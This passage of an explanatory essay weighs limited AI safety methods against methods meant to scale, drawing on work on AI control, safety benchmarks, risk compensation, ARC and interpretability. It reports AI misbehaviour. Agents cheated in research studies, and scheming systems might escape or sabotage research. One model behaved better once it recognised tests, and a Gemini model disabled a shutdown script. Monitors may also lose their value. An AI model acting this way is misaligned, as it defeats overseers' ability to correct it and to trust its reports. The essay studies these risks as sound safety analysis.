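A commenter on *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The labels also record what researchers prefer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could score badly.

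A larger test would at least reduce the noise. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals that reviewers rated for soundness. A score based on one yes-or-no question per proposal would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. However, the proposals cover machine learning in general, and a sound study isn't worth doing if its question is unimportant.

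### How much judgement matters

Wen and colleagues doubt that automated researchers need good taste. Trying many different ideas may produce equally good results, depending on how many the researchers can test. If one idea in 50 works, an agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works by testing 150 at random, but only a 6% chance by testing three.

The agents in both studies could test ideas quickly because each training run was short. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. At the latest rate of progress METR has reported, AI time horizons would grow nearly 1.8-fold in those 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, which has quicker feedback. They suggest training models to predict which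 experiments will work, but those models would need the kind of judgement that *TASTE* found to be weak.

### Checking the work or trusting its source

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate research. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader could judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by checking its equations or by finding out who wrote it and how. Most evaluation combines the two, and people rely more on the source when they can't check the work.

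Chen and colleagues could mostly check an agent's work without trusting its reasoning, because they could train a model with the agent's method and measure the results. Carlsmith calls tasks with such a clear measure "number go up" tasks. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which people have to decide what an experiment means and what to try next. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that too, because further experiments can expose mistakes and people have a good record of evaluating such work.

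He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats, planning overall strategy or deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and in similar fields, such as philosophy, they often keep disagreeing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this kind of research could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Wentworth similarly predicts that much of it would be slop.

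When a human colleague's argument is hard to check, it helps to know that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. Developers have less evidence that AI systems are trying to do this, and the cheating in both studies is a reason not to trust those agents with work that nobody can score. Carlsmith suggests getting better evidence by studying how behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't, and by examining models' internal workings. A scheming AI could distort both kinds of evidence.

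Developers could also try to train an AI to seek the truth, as Clymer proposes, which would give people grounds to trust conclusions they couldn't check themselves. That trust would still depend on the AI continuing to seek the truth on questions harder than those used in training.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to make the rest easier to evaluate. Large numbers of automated researchers could test ways of overseeing stronger systems, study how models generalise and look for signs of scheming. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of top human experts, without major conceptual advances that only argument can test. The agents' success on measurable failures makes the first step of this plan more plausible. The later steps are harder to test. As Carlsmith acknowledges, experiments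 on overseeing conceptual work need questions with known answers, and fields like philosophy have few.

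## Whether partial methods create false confidence

The most serious objection to limited methods is that they could leave people in more danger than if nobody had developed them. Developers might conclude from a method's success on today's systems that they can handle much more capable ones, or the method might help them build those systems sooner.

Anti-lock brakes can have similar drawbacks. They help a driver stop on a wet road, which makes driving at the same speed safer, but a driver who speeds up because of them may be no safer than before. A driver who expects them to work just as well on ice could crash.

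Some critics think developers will trust their safety methods too much. Others think these methods can do harm even when developers understand the risks, because the methods change what developers choose to do.

### Mistaking slop for a solution

In 2025, Wentworth argued that research on controlling early AI systems addresses only a small part of the danger. His simplified model has two important stages: early AI of roughly human level that can transform research, and superintelligence. Control research tries to stop the early systems from scheming successfully. He accepts that the risk of them succeeding may be between 2% and 20%, but he expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence.

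His typical route to disaster, which involves no scheming, begins when a company builds an early system and asks it how to align superintelligence. The system produces slop that looks fine at first glance. The company can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and its alignment team has only worked on weaker systems. It concludes that it has a solution, applies it and lets the AI improve itself, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

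Wentworth describes several variations. A flattering AI might find clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. Researchers might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get reassurances with subtle holes in them, because an argument that convinces them is much easier to find than a real solution. They might also establish correctly that the AI isn't scheming and trust its research for that reason, even though an honest AI can still be wrong about alignment.

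He also doubts that lessons from early systems will carry over. Suppose developers make AI more capable by letting it reason for far longer, until the record of its reasoning resembles the conversations of a whole society. Humans could read only a fraction of it. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, so a monitor that looks for such passages would no longer reveal much.

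A commenter asked whether developers could first test their AI systems in fields with checkable answers. Wentworth expects the same systems to produce real breakthroughs in those fields but slop in alignment. Where evaluators can't check an answer, training rewards whatever appeals to their biases. The weak results in *TASTE* fit this prediction, although that study tested how well models judge proposals, not how well they write them.

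Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but it did not persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks stopping early scheming systems from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, is robustly good, and that sceptics have to explain why it would be safe to ignore the problem. He also wants more work on getting useful research out of AI systems that aren't scheming, though he doesn't count that as control.

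About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

But even if Wentworth is right, he has shown that control is insufficient, not that it does harm. A company with no control methods, whose early AI never schemed, could make the same mistake about slop. Control would do harm only if its success made companies more willing to go ahead.

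One commenter suggested that partial methods could create false confidence by preventing small disasters that would have alarmed people into taking alignment seriously. Nobody would then be ready for an AI capable enough to get around the control methods. Another expected controlled AI systems to help researchers produce convincing evidence of danger, which would make people more cautious. Much depends on whether developers publish evidence of the incidents they prevent, since a blocked escape attempt can alarm other people only if they learn about it.

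### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers can also misjudge the methods they already use if safety scores improve for reasons unrelated to those methods. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and tests how easily common safety benchmarks allow this.

The researchers first collected chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is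 the reverse of the other.

| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that match human preferences | 0.79 |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
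| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. With only 26 chat models in the study, two unrelated rankings could easily correlate at up to about 0.4 in either direction by chance. The results in the middle of the table therefore show only that there was no strong link with capability.

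A safety score can improve simply because a model becomes more capable. This can happen when measuring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error to p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, only because the second knows more. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy in language models had a correlation of 0.96 with results on the Brier score, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

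A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, even if truthfulness scores correlate highly with capability. But its developer can't credit the improvement to its safety methods, or assume that other dangers have shrunk too. The last row of the table shows that more capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, separated the two effects more directly. They asked models to plan tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table would complete the task but endanger the child, so a safe plan would shut it in a drawer instead. The share of tasks that a model completed safely was close to how often its plans worked multiplied by how often it avoided danger.

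The share of plans that worked rose from 0.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52.5% for one with 405 billion, while the share that avoided danger rose only from 41% to 52%. Multiplying the two shares gives a safe completion rate of about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one. The large model would still have reached about 22% if it had been no better than the small one at avoiding danger. Someone who looked only at safe completions would therefore mistake what was mostly an improvement in planning for a large improvement in safety.

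Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger much more often, in 71–81% of cases. Zhang and colleagues can't tell which parts of the models' training were responsible, but the results show that danger avoidance can improve.

Other recent studies found that the link between safety and capability varies. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *aiXamine* (2026), safety scores rose with model size up to about 4 billion parameters and improved much less after that. Differences in alignment training had large effects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes from earlier research that some safety properties improve with scale, others get worse, and many show no clear trend.

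The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Results on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with one way of scoring the benchmark and at 0.16 with another. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested 18 models.

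BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked results on reasoning tests more closely than it tracked results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a model.

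Most benchmarks also count failures without measuring how severe they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, finds that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. If a new model fails half as often as the last one, but each failure does ten times as much damage because the model is more capable, its safety score improves while the expected harm rises fivefold. A developer's scores could therefore rise for years while its safety methods approached their ceiling.

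### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Suppose instead that developers judge their methods correctly. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that successful safety work can still do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow an AI's release until the problem is solved. They may still release an AI with an unsolved illegible problem, because such problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

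Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay releasing an AI. Suppose leaders will hold back a powerful AI until researchers fix a fault that everyone can see, which will take four years. Other researchers need three years to solve a hidden problem, so they will finish before the release. If extra effort fixes the visible fault in two years, leaders will release the AI a year before anyone has solved the hidden problem.

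Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, lists examples, including that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on their safety research, and that people tend to neglect risks while trying to do good.

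This argument fits limited methods well because they usually fix failures that people can already see in existing systems, while failures above a method's ceiling may not have appeared yet. Developers could solve every visible problem and still have no method that works on the next generation of AI.

Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting until the visible problems are solved, which several commenters doubted they would do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these commenters are right, solving a visible problem makes the released system safer and hardly changes the release date. The argument is therefore stronger for cautious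 developers than for reckless ones.

Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something plainly good because others might respond badly. Dai answered that the same reasoning would excuse research on making AI more capable, since that also does harm only if people deploy AI before it is safe. The commenter was less worried about unfounded confidence than about solutions that make the hidden problems worse, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

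Work on visible problems can also help with hidden ones. Dai attributes to Christiano the view that researchers sometimes have to solve the visible problem first, because aligning today's models teaches them skills they will need to align stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether some less visible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter noted that problems become legible gradually, so working on a partly understood one may help other people see it. This suggests that researchers who improve a limited method should also publish where they expect it to fail, so that leaders still have a reason to wait after the improvement removes one.

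### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models more exactly when safety improvements backfire. In its model, two countries compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. At each stage, a country can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A more powerful version improves a country's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

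Stafford and colleagues rate how bad each outcome is for a country, with winning the race at 0, a disaster at 1, and losing the race at e, a number between 0 and 1 that they call enmity. When e is close to 1, a country thinks losing would be almost as bad as a disaster.

Making the most powerful version of a technology safer lowers the risk each time a country uses it, but may also persuade countries to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, neither country uses the technology while the gap between them lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader uses a weaker version, but if the other country catches up, both switch to their most powerful versions.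 Below about 17%, both use their most powerful versions throughout. As the technology becomes safer, the total risk jumps at both the 20% and 17% thresholds.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two equally advanced countries must each choose between a cautious version with a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful one with risk b. If they choose the same version, each is equally likely to use it first, and whichever does so either causes a disaster or wins. If they choose differently, the country with the powerful version goes first.

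If both countries are cautious, each has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.98 × e/2. A country that switches to the powerful version while its rival stays cautious is sure to go first, so its expected loss is b. With e = 0.3, the expected loss when both are cautious is 0.167, so each country has a reason to switch if b is 10% but not if b is 20%. With e = 0.6, that loss rises to 0.314, so both countries use the powerful version even when b is 20%.

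| Risk of the powerful version | Total risk with enmity of 0.3 | Total risk with enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% (both cautious) | 20% (both powerful) |
| 10% | 10% (both powerful) | 10% (both powerful) |
| 1% | 1% (both powerful) | 1% (both powerful) |

With lower enmity, halving the risk of the powerful version makes a disaster five times as likely. Improving that version lowers the chance of disaster only if its risk falls below the 2% that the countries faced originally. With higher enmity, every improvement lowers the chance of disaster, because the countries were already using the powerful version.

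The 2% figure assumes that each country expects the other to be cautious. If each expected the other to use the powerful version, both would use it at either level of enmity, and making it safer would always help. Stafford and colleagues likewise study the safest outcome that neither country has a reason to abandon, and they acknowledge that real rivals may fail to reach it. They prove that, for countries that start out evenly matched, risk compensation can raise the total risk if the weaker version is safe enough and works moderately well.

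Both countries in this model know the true risks, so neither has false confidence. Adding false confidence can raise the total risk. Suppose a limited method appears to cut the risk of the powerful version from 20% to 10%, but works only in tests. If enmity is 0.3, both countries switch to the powerful version and the total risk rises from 2% to 20%. If enmity is 0.6, the total risk stays at 20% because both were already using that version. Overestimating a method therefore increases risk most for the developers who would otherwise be most cautious.

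Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that people should give up safety research. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until the results would reduce the risk substantially, or make a weaker version of the technology safer so that countries have less reason to use the powerful one. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the lowest achievable risk.

Their model concerns rival states, but AI companies face a similar trade-off. If companies already release the most capable systems they can, as the critics of Dai's assumption believe, they resemble the countries with high enmity, and safer methods reduce the risk. If some companies are holding back a system because they can't make it safe, a small improvement in safety methods could lead them to release it.

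### Whether safety work speeds up AI

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a broader objection. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people to create destructive technologies, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. Aligning one company's system would not remove that danger, because others could build systems without the same restrictions. He also argues that alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, so companies develop it faster.

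Nielsen compares the focus on alignment to a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics and decides to strengthen weak arms. That helps at first, but a swimmer who trains only for arm strength will end up with a weightlifter's build and swim worse. Nielsen thinks alignment is likewise one part of making superintelligence safe, and that many researchers have mistaken it for the whole.

A commenter raised a similar objection to Shlegeris, arguing that methods for getting useful research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Shlegeris replied that this objection counts against almost anything that gives developers more options while AI is advancing rapidly, but that its breadth doesn't make it wrong. He still thinks it is a good bet to develop methods that let people get the same benefit from AI with less risk. The commenter answered that the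 objection applies to most alignment plans that don't include a pause.

The objection has less force against some methods than others. Greenblatt pointed out that preventing scheming AIs from sabotaging research speeds up work on superintelligence only if they would otherwise have sabotaged that work. Another commenter thought they would be more likely to sabotage safety research, partly because capability research has clearer measures of success, which make poor work easier to spot. In that case, preventing sabotage would help safety research more than capability research. A sceptic doubted this, because earlier AI systems would also have a reason to obstruct capability research if a superintelligence might destroy them along with humanity.

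There is little evidence about what developers do after a safety method seems to work. Nielsen's main example is RLHF, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots often gave offensive answers. RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite, and Nielsen thinks RLHF was crucial to its launch. ChatGPT became one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history and helped start a heavily funded race to build superintelligence.

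This example shows a safety method making AI more commercially successful, but it is weaker evidence of false confidence. Companies could have wanted to build stronger systems for the money alone, whatever they thought of RLHF as a safety method. The example also doesn't show how much sooner the race began. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots polite, so they would probably have found another way, perhaps a year or two later. How much that delay would have mattered depends on what safety researchers could have done without ChatGPT-like systems to study.

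Developers' own records would be better evidence. They could show whether a company shortened its testing, gave its AI systems more access or moved up a release because a new monitor had performed well, or whether it kept its schedule and used the monitor to catch more failures. Without such records, risk compensation among AI developers remains a plausible prediction supported by one suggestive case.

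## Dividing effort between limited methods and methods meant to scale

Safety researchers are scarce, and those who improve a monitor or a training method have less time for methods meant to scale. Dividing their effort sensibly requires comparing the benefits of a limited method if it works with the consequences if it fails.

### A formula for a limited method's value

If a limited method's ceiling proves high enough, the method removes some risk directly. If the ceiling is too low, the method can still gain time, which gives people a better chance of finding another approach. But it may also give developers false confidence that carries them past the ceiling. In words:

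value = (chance the ceiling is high enough × risk removed) + (chance it is too low × extra chance of finding another approach) − (chance it is too low × extra chance that false confidence carries developers past it)

Let p be the chance that the ceiling is too low, r the risk removed if it is high enough, a the extra chance of finding another approach, and f the extra chance of going too far through false confidence. Then:

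V = (1 − p)r + pa − pf

For simplicity, the formula treats a and f as points of takeover risk. This assumes that developers who found no other approach, or who went past the ceiling, would always lose control, though they might still stop in time.

The table works through two cases with invented inputs.

| | Ceiling probably high enough | Ceiling probably too low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ceiling is too low (p) | 25% | 90% |
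| Risk removed if it is high enough (r) | 3 points | 3 points |
| Better chance of another approach if it is not (a) | 10 points | 1 point |
| Gain before counting false confidence | 4.75 points | 1.2 points |
| False confidence that would cancel the gain (f) | 19 points | 1.3 points |

In the first case, the gain is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75 points. False confidence does harm only if the ceiling is too low, which has a 25% chance, so it would have to add 19 points of risk when that happens to cancel the gain. In the second case, 1.3 points would be enough. In general, the gain disappears when f reaches a + r(1 − p)/p.

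The two cases differ in both p and a. If only p increased to 90%, the gain would rise to 9.3 points, because the extra time would matter in more cases. Someone who expects low ceilings therefore needs another reason to dismiss limited methods, such as thinking that people would waste the time or that false confidence is common.

### Which inputs people disagree about

Christiano's guess of 20-30% is an estimate of p for existing methods as a group. Rogero and Yudkowsky would put it much higher. A judgment of a whole company can depend heavily on p. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but within the range its approaches can solve, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that range.

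Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree mainly about *r*, because they disagree about how much of the danger comes from scheming by early AI systems. The value of *a* depends heavily on how much AI can help with safety research, and Carlsmith and Greenblatt are more hopeful about that than Rogero and Christiano.

Wentworth and Dai give reasons to expect a high f, though Dai's argument doesn't require anyone to misjudge a method. Critics who think companies would release their systems anyway should expect a low f, since false confidence can't change a decision developers have already made. Barak thinks existing methods won't scale, which implies a high p, but he also expects failures to grow visibly from one model to the next. That would lower f, at least if developers act on what they see.

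Researchers can estimate *r* for some harms by testing a method on current systems. They have little evidence about *a* and almost none about *f*, although these two inputs determine whether a method with a low ceiling is worth having.

### From one method to a budget

The formula gives the value of a limited method by itself. Dividing a budget also requires an estimate of what the same effort would achieve if put into methods meant to scale.

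Suppose each doubling of effort on limited methods produces the gains in the table, 4.75 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Suppose also that each doubling of effort on methods meant to scale removes 5 points of risk, but only if the limited methods' ceilings are too low. The chance of that is 25% in the first case and 90% in the second, so the average reduction is 1.25 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

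If every doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress, the best split is in proportion to the value of a doubling for each kind of method. Methods meant to scale should then get about 21% of the effort in the first case and 79% in the second. Even someone fairly confident in limited methods would put about a fifth of the effort into methods meant to scale, because an added researcher achieves more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one.

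The real returns may be much less smooth. An ambitious theory may be useless until someone completes it, so a small team could spend years on it and contribute nothing. Researchers also can't switch freely between the two kinds of work, since a person who is very good at building monitors may be a mediocre theorist.

### Designing for an all-powerful AI

The most demanding standard for a safety method is whether it would work on an AI with no limits. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. The AI passes the test if it would stay aligned, avoid catastrophic outcomes or fail safely. If the result would be a catastrophe, he argues, they have written a program that in some sense wants to hurt them, and only its ignorance and weakness hold it back. He asks why anyone would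 use computing power that way when they could write different code.

A plan that relies on monitoring to contain a misaligned AI fails this test, because an all-powerful AI could get around any monitor. The test is useful for identifying plans that depend on the AI staying weak. But it is a poor guide to dividing effort, because nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable AI that would pass. If every available method fails, the test can't help developers choose which ones to improve.

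Commenters on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, discussed whether people could instead keep a superior opponent at a big enough disadvantage. One pointed out that a person can beat Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, if it starts without its queen. Safeguards might handicap a superintelligence in a similar way.

Others replied that Stockfish learned to play ordinary chess, whereas a superintelligence would know about the safeguards and plan for them. Another program, LeelaQueenOdds, specialises in playing without its queen and reportedly performs at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limits, which is well above most amateurs. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to follow the rules of the game. One commenter said everyone agrees that a human could beat a god with a large enough advantage, but that this isn't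 very useful because it is hard to tell how large the advantage must be. Developers have similar trouble telling where a capability ceiling is.

Carlsmith wants people to make whatever improvements most raise the overall chance of success. He separates the "problem profile" (the facts about how hard alignment is), which people can't change, from the "competence profile" (how well civilisation responds), which they can improve. The overall chance of success is the chance of facing each possible problem multiplied by the chance of coping with it, added up over all the possible problems. He thinks robustness to the worst case may be very difficult to achieve and "not the best target for marginal resources".

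Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and it disturbs him that so many approaches seem to amount to a plan to die if it is. He does not conclude that people should ignore the hard cases, and his approach can justify a lot of work on them, as long as the work has a realistic chance of helping. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the problem is extremely hard, work that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in that case is worth as much as work that raises it by 2.5 points in all other cases.

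### A scale of alignment difficulty

How much work the hard cases deserve depends partly on how likely they are. A ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, published in 2023 and revised a year later, sorts the possibilities by which techniques would be enough.

At levels 1 to 3, developers can succeed with careful use of human feedback or similar methods, though a careless developer could still cause a disaster. Most failures are honest mistakes about what people want, and developers can fix them with patches and further testing.

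From level 4 to level 7, AI systems get better at hiding their failures. A system that gets perfect feedback from people has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear. Developers first need AI help to oversee such systems, and later need tools for examining their internal workings. At level 7, systems routinely defeat even these methods, but people can still contain them and learn from experiments.

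Levels 8 and above on the scale describe scenarios with something like Soares's sharp left turn, so researchers would learn little from experiments on weaker systems and would need to understand in advance how AI systems generalise. The top level is the scenario in which alignment is impossible even in theory.

The levels describe how hard the problem is, not capability ceilings, but they help in estimating p. For example, a researcher might assign a 40% chance to levels 1 to 3, 45% to levels 4 to 7, and 15% to levels 8 to 10. A technique that works only up to level 3 would then have a 60% chance of being inadequate, and one that works up to level 7 would have a 15% chance.

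Work on the higher levels also takes more effort. Researchers can't yet demonstrate many of the failures they expect there, so they have to use toy models that may be unrepresentative. Checking that a technique works is also harder. A high score on a truthfulness benchmark may be enough at the lower levels, but at the higher ones even long, realistic simulations could give false reassurance.

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested working on techniques slightly ahead of the current state of the art and moving to harder ones later. The scale's creators think this may be the wrong order for someone who expects alignment to be hard. Companies will probably perfect the easier techniques anyway, because those techniques make AI products more useful. If the techniques aren't sufficient, extra safety work on them may mostly hide alignment failures. The creators make exceptions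 for techniques that companies might not develop by themselves and for those that researchers must master before working on harder ones.

Companies will pay for research on making chatbots follow instructions, because customers want that. They have less commercial reason to pay for methods that detect sabotage of safety research, so a safety researcher might add more by working on those, even if both kinds of method stop working at the same capability level.

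Bootstrapping makes it harder to decide how to divide effort. In one example, a level 4 technique makes AI systems safe enough to automate the level 6 work of examining other systems' internals. If those results then helped reduce overall risk substantially, humans would only have had to solve a level 4 problem.

### ARC as a backup

Christiano has chosen to work on the harder cases. He wants ARC to provide a backup in case existing methods fail, and he thinks the safety community undervalues such work. He also thinks it makes sense for many researchers to keep working on existing methods. In his view, the large majority of alignment research should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising fundamentally new methods.

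ARC's plan starts from the fact that nobody understands why neural networks work. GPT-5.6 solves most randomly generated simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works, so they have to run it to find out. By contrast, when a simulation of billiard balls surprises physicists, they can nearly always explain the result eventually. Christiano and many others think this lack of understanding is at the root of the alignment problem, because people can't tell in which new situations a model will stop behaving well.

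ARC wants to proceed in three steps:

1. Find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves during training.
2. Use them to predict how the model will behave in new situations.
3. Use those predictions to define a better loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

For example, developers might learn from an explanation that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. They could then correct this without giving the model a dangerous opportunity to lie. ARC's method might keep working above the ceilings of existing methods because it doesn't depend on the overseer being able to judge the model's answers.

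The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered and explained many phenomena by hand, and ARC hopes that the kind of automated search that trains networks could likewise explain what those networks learn. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

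He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller ways it might help, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, a relative reduction of 2%.

ARC's work now would reduce the expected risk by much less than the 10% chance of success might suggest, because success would not remove all the risk and someone might achieve it without that work. Suppose success would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and 40% of the chance of success depends on ARC doing the work now. Then the expected reduction is 10% × 40% × 10 percentage points, or 0.4 percentage points. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a project that would transform alignment if it worked can have a modest expected effect.

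Christiano still considers this better than nearly all the alternatives. If every safety project with similar resources were as promising, he argues, some would succeed and greatly reduce the risk. If each independently removed 2% of the remaining risk, it would take about 34 projects to halve it. ARC's bet is also specific enough that, if it fails, he thinks its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. They could then move to something else.

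Christiano himself says one of the main arguments against working at ARC is that developers may fail to implement methods that could have scaled. In that case, better monitoring at a large company might do more good than a new theory.

Windows on Theory gives another reason to doubt projects like ARC's. It predicts that future AI systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so safety methods that show no sign of working on current models are unlikely to work later. It recommends devoting a constant and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety, including monitoring, instead of using AI for safety first and for everything else later. It also warns that good practices take time to spread. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used security function, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020. If a better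 safety method arrived only months before companies needed it, they could therefore adopt it too late.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Interpretability researchers have already faced this choice. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internals. The ambitious version aims for a nearly complete explanation, which makes it a method meant to scale. Christiano considers it quite similar to ARC's approach. Less ambitious versions use partial understanding to solve particular safety problems.

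In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from the ambitious version of interpretability to the practical one. Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda described the next step in a talk soon afterwards, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when it was told about a test with its activity when it was told about a real user. They subtracted the difference to make the model less inclined to think it was in a test, and the rate rose to about 8%.

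This simple technique mainly reduced f in the formula. A developer who believed the 0% figure could have become far too confident. The technique required very little understanding of the model and may stop working on models that represent tests differently. But it helped Anthropic with a decision the company had to make at the time.

The team had also learned from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into components that people may be able to interpret. For much of 2024, it improved how accurately these components reconstructed the original activity, without knowing what a better score would make possible. Testing the components on practical tasks taught it more. They were good at revealing things about a model that nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools were usually better at detecting something already known. The team had expected detectors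 built from the components to stay more accurate on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't.

Nanda and colleagues now judge their research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that should indicate progress towards a larger goal. When they explore something out of curiosity, they aim to check within about two weeks whether the work is productive. They also try the simplest method first. In one experiment, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

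The team claims that the next researcher should probably do practical work, because ambitious work appeals to researchers and already attracts more of them than its value justifies. It still thinks some fraction of the field should continue with ambitious work, though its members disagree about how much.

Nanda also doubts that the ambitious version has a high enough ceiling. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligence. He thinks people must either not build it, rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or accept the risk of building it without reliable safeguards. If he is right, every available method is limited, and a method's benefits before superintelligence matter most. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that those benefits "would be enough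 to justify investment".

### The case for keeping the ambitious version

One commenter on the announcement thought much of the field had given up on solving alignment and settled for small reductions in risk. The commenter argued that people can rarely predict how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen the effects of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. Others replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk even if nobody solves alignment. The two sides disagreed partly about p, since small improvements to existing methods are much more worthwhile if those methods don't have to be replaced.

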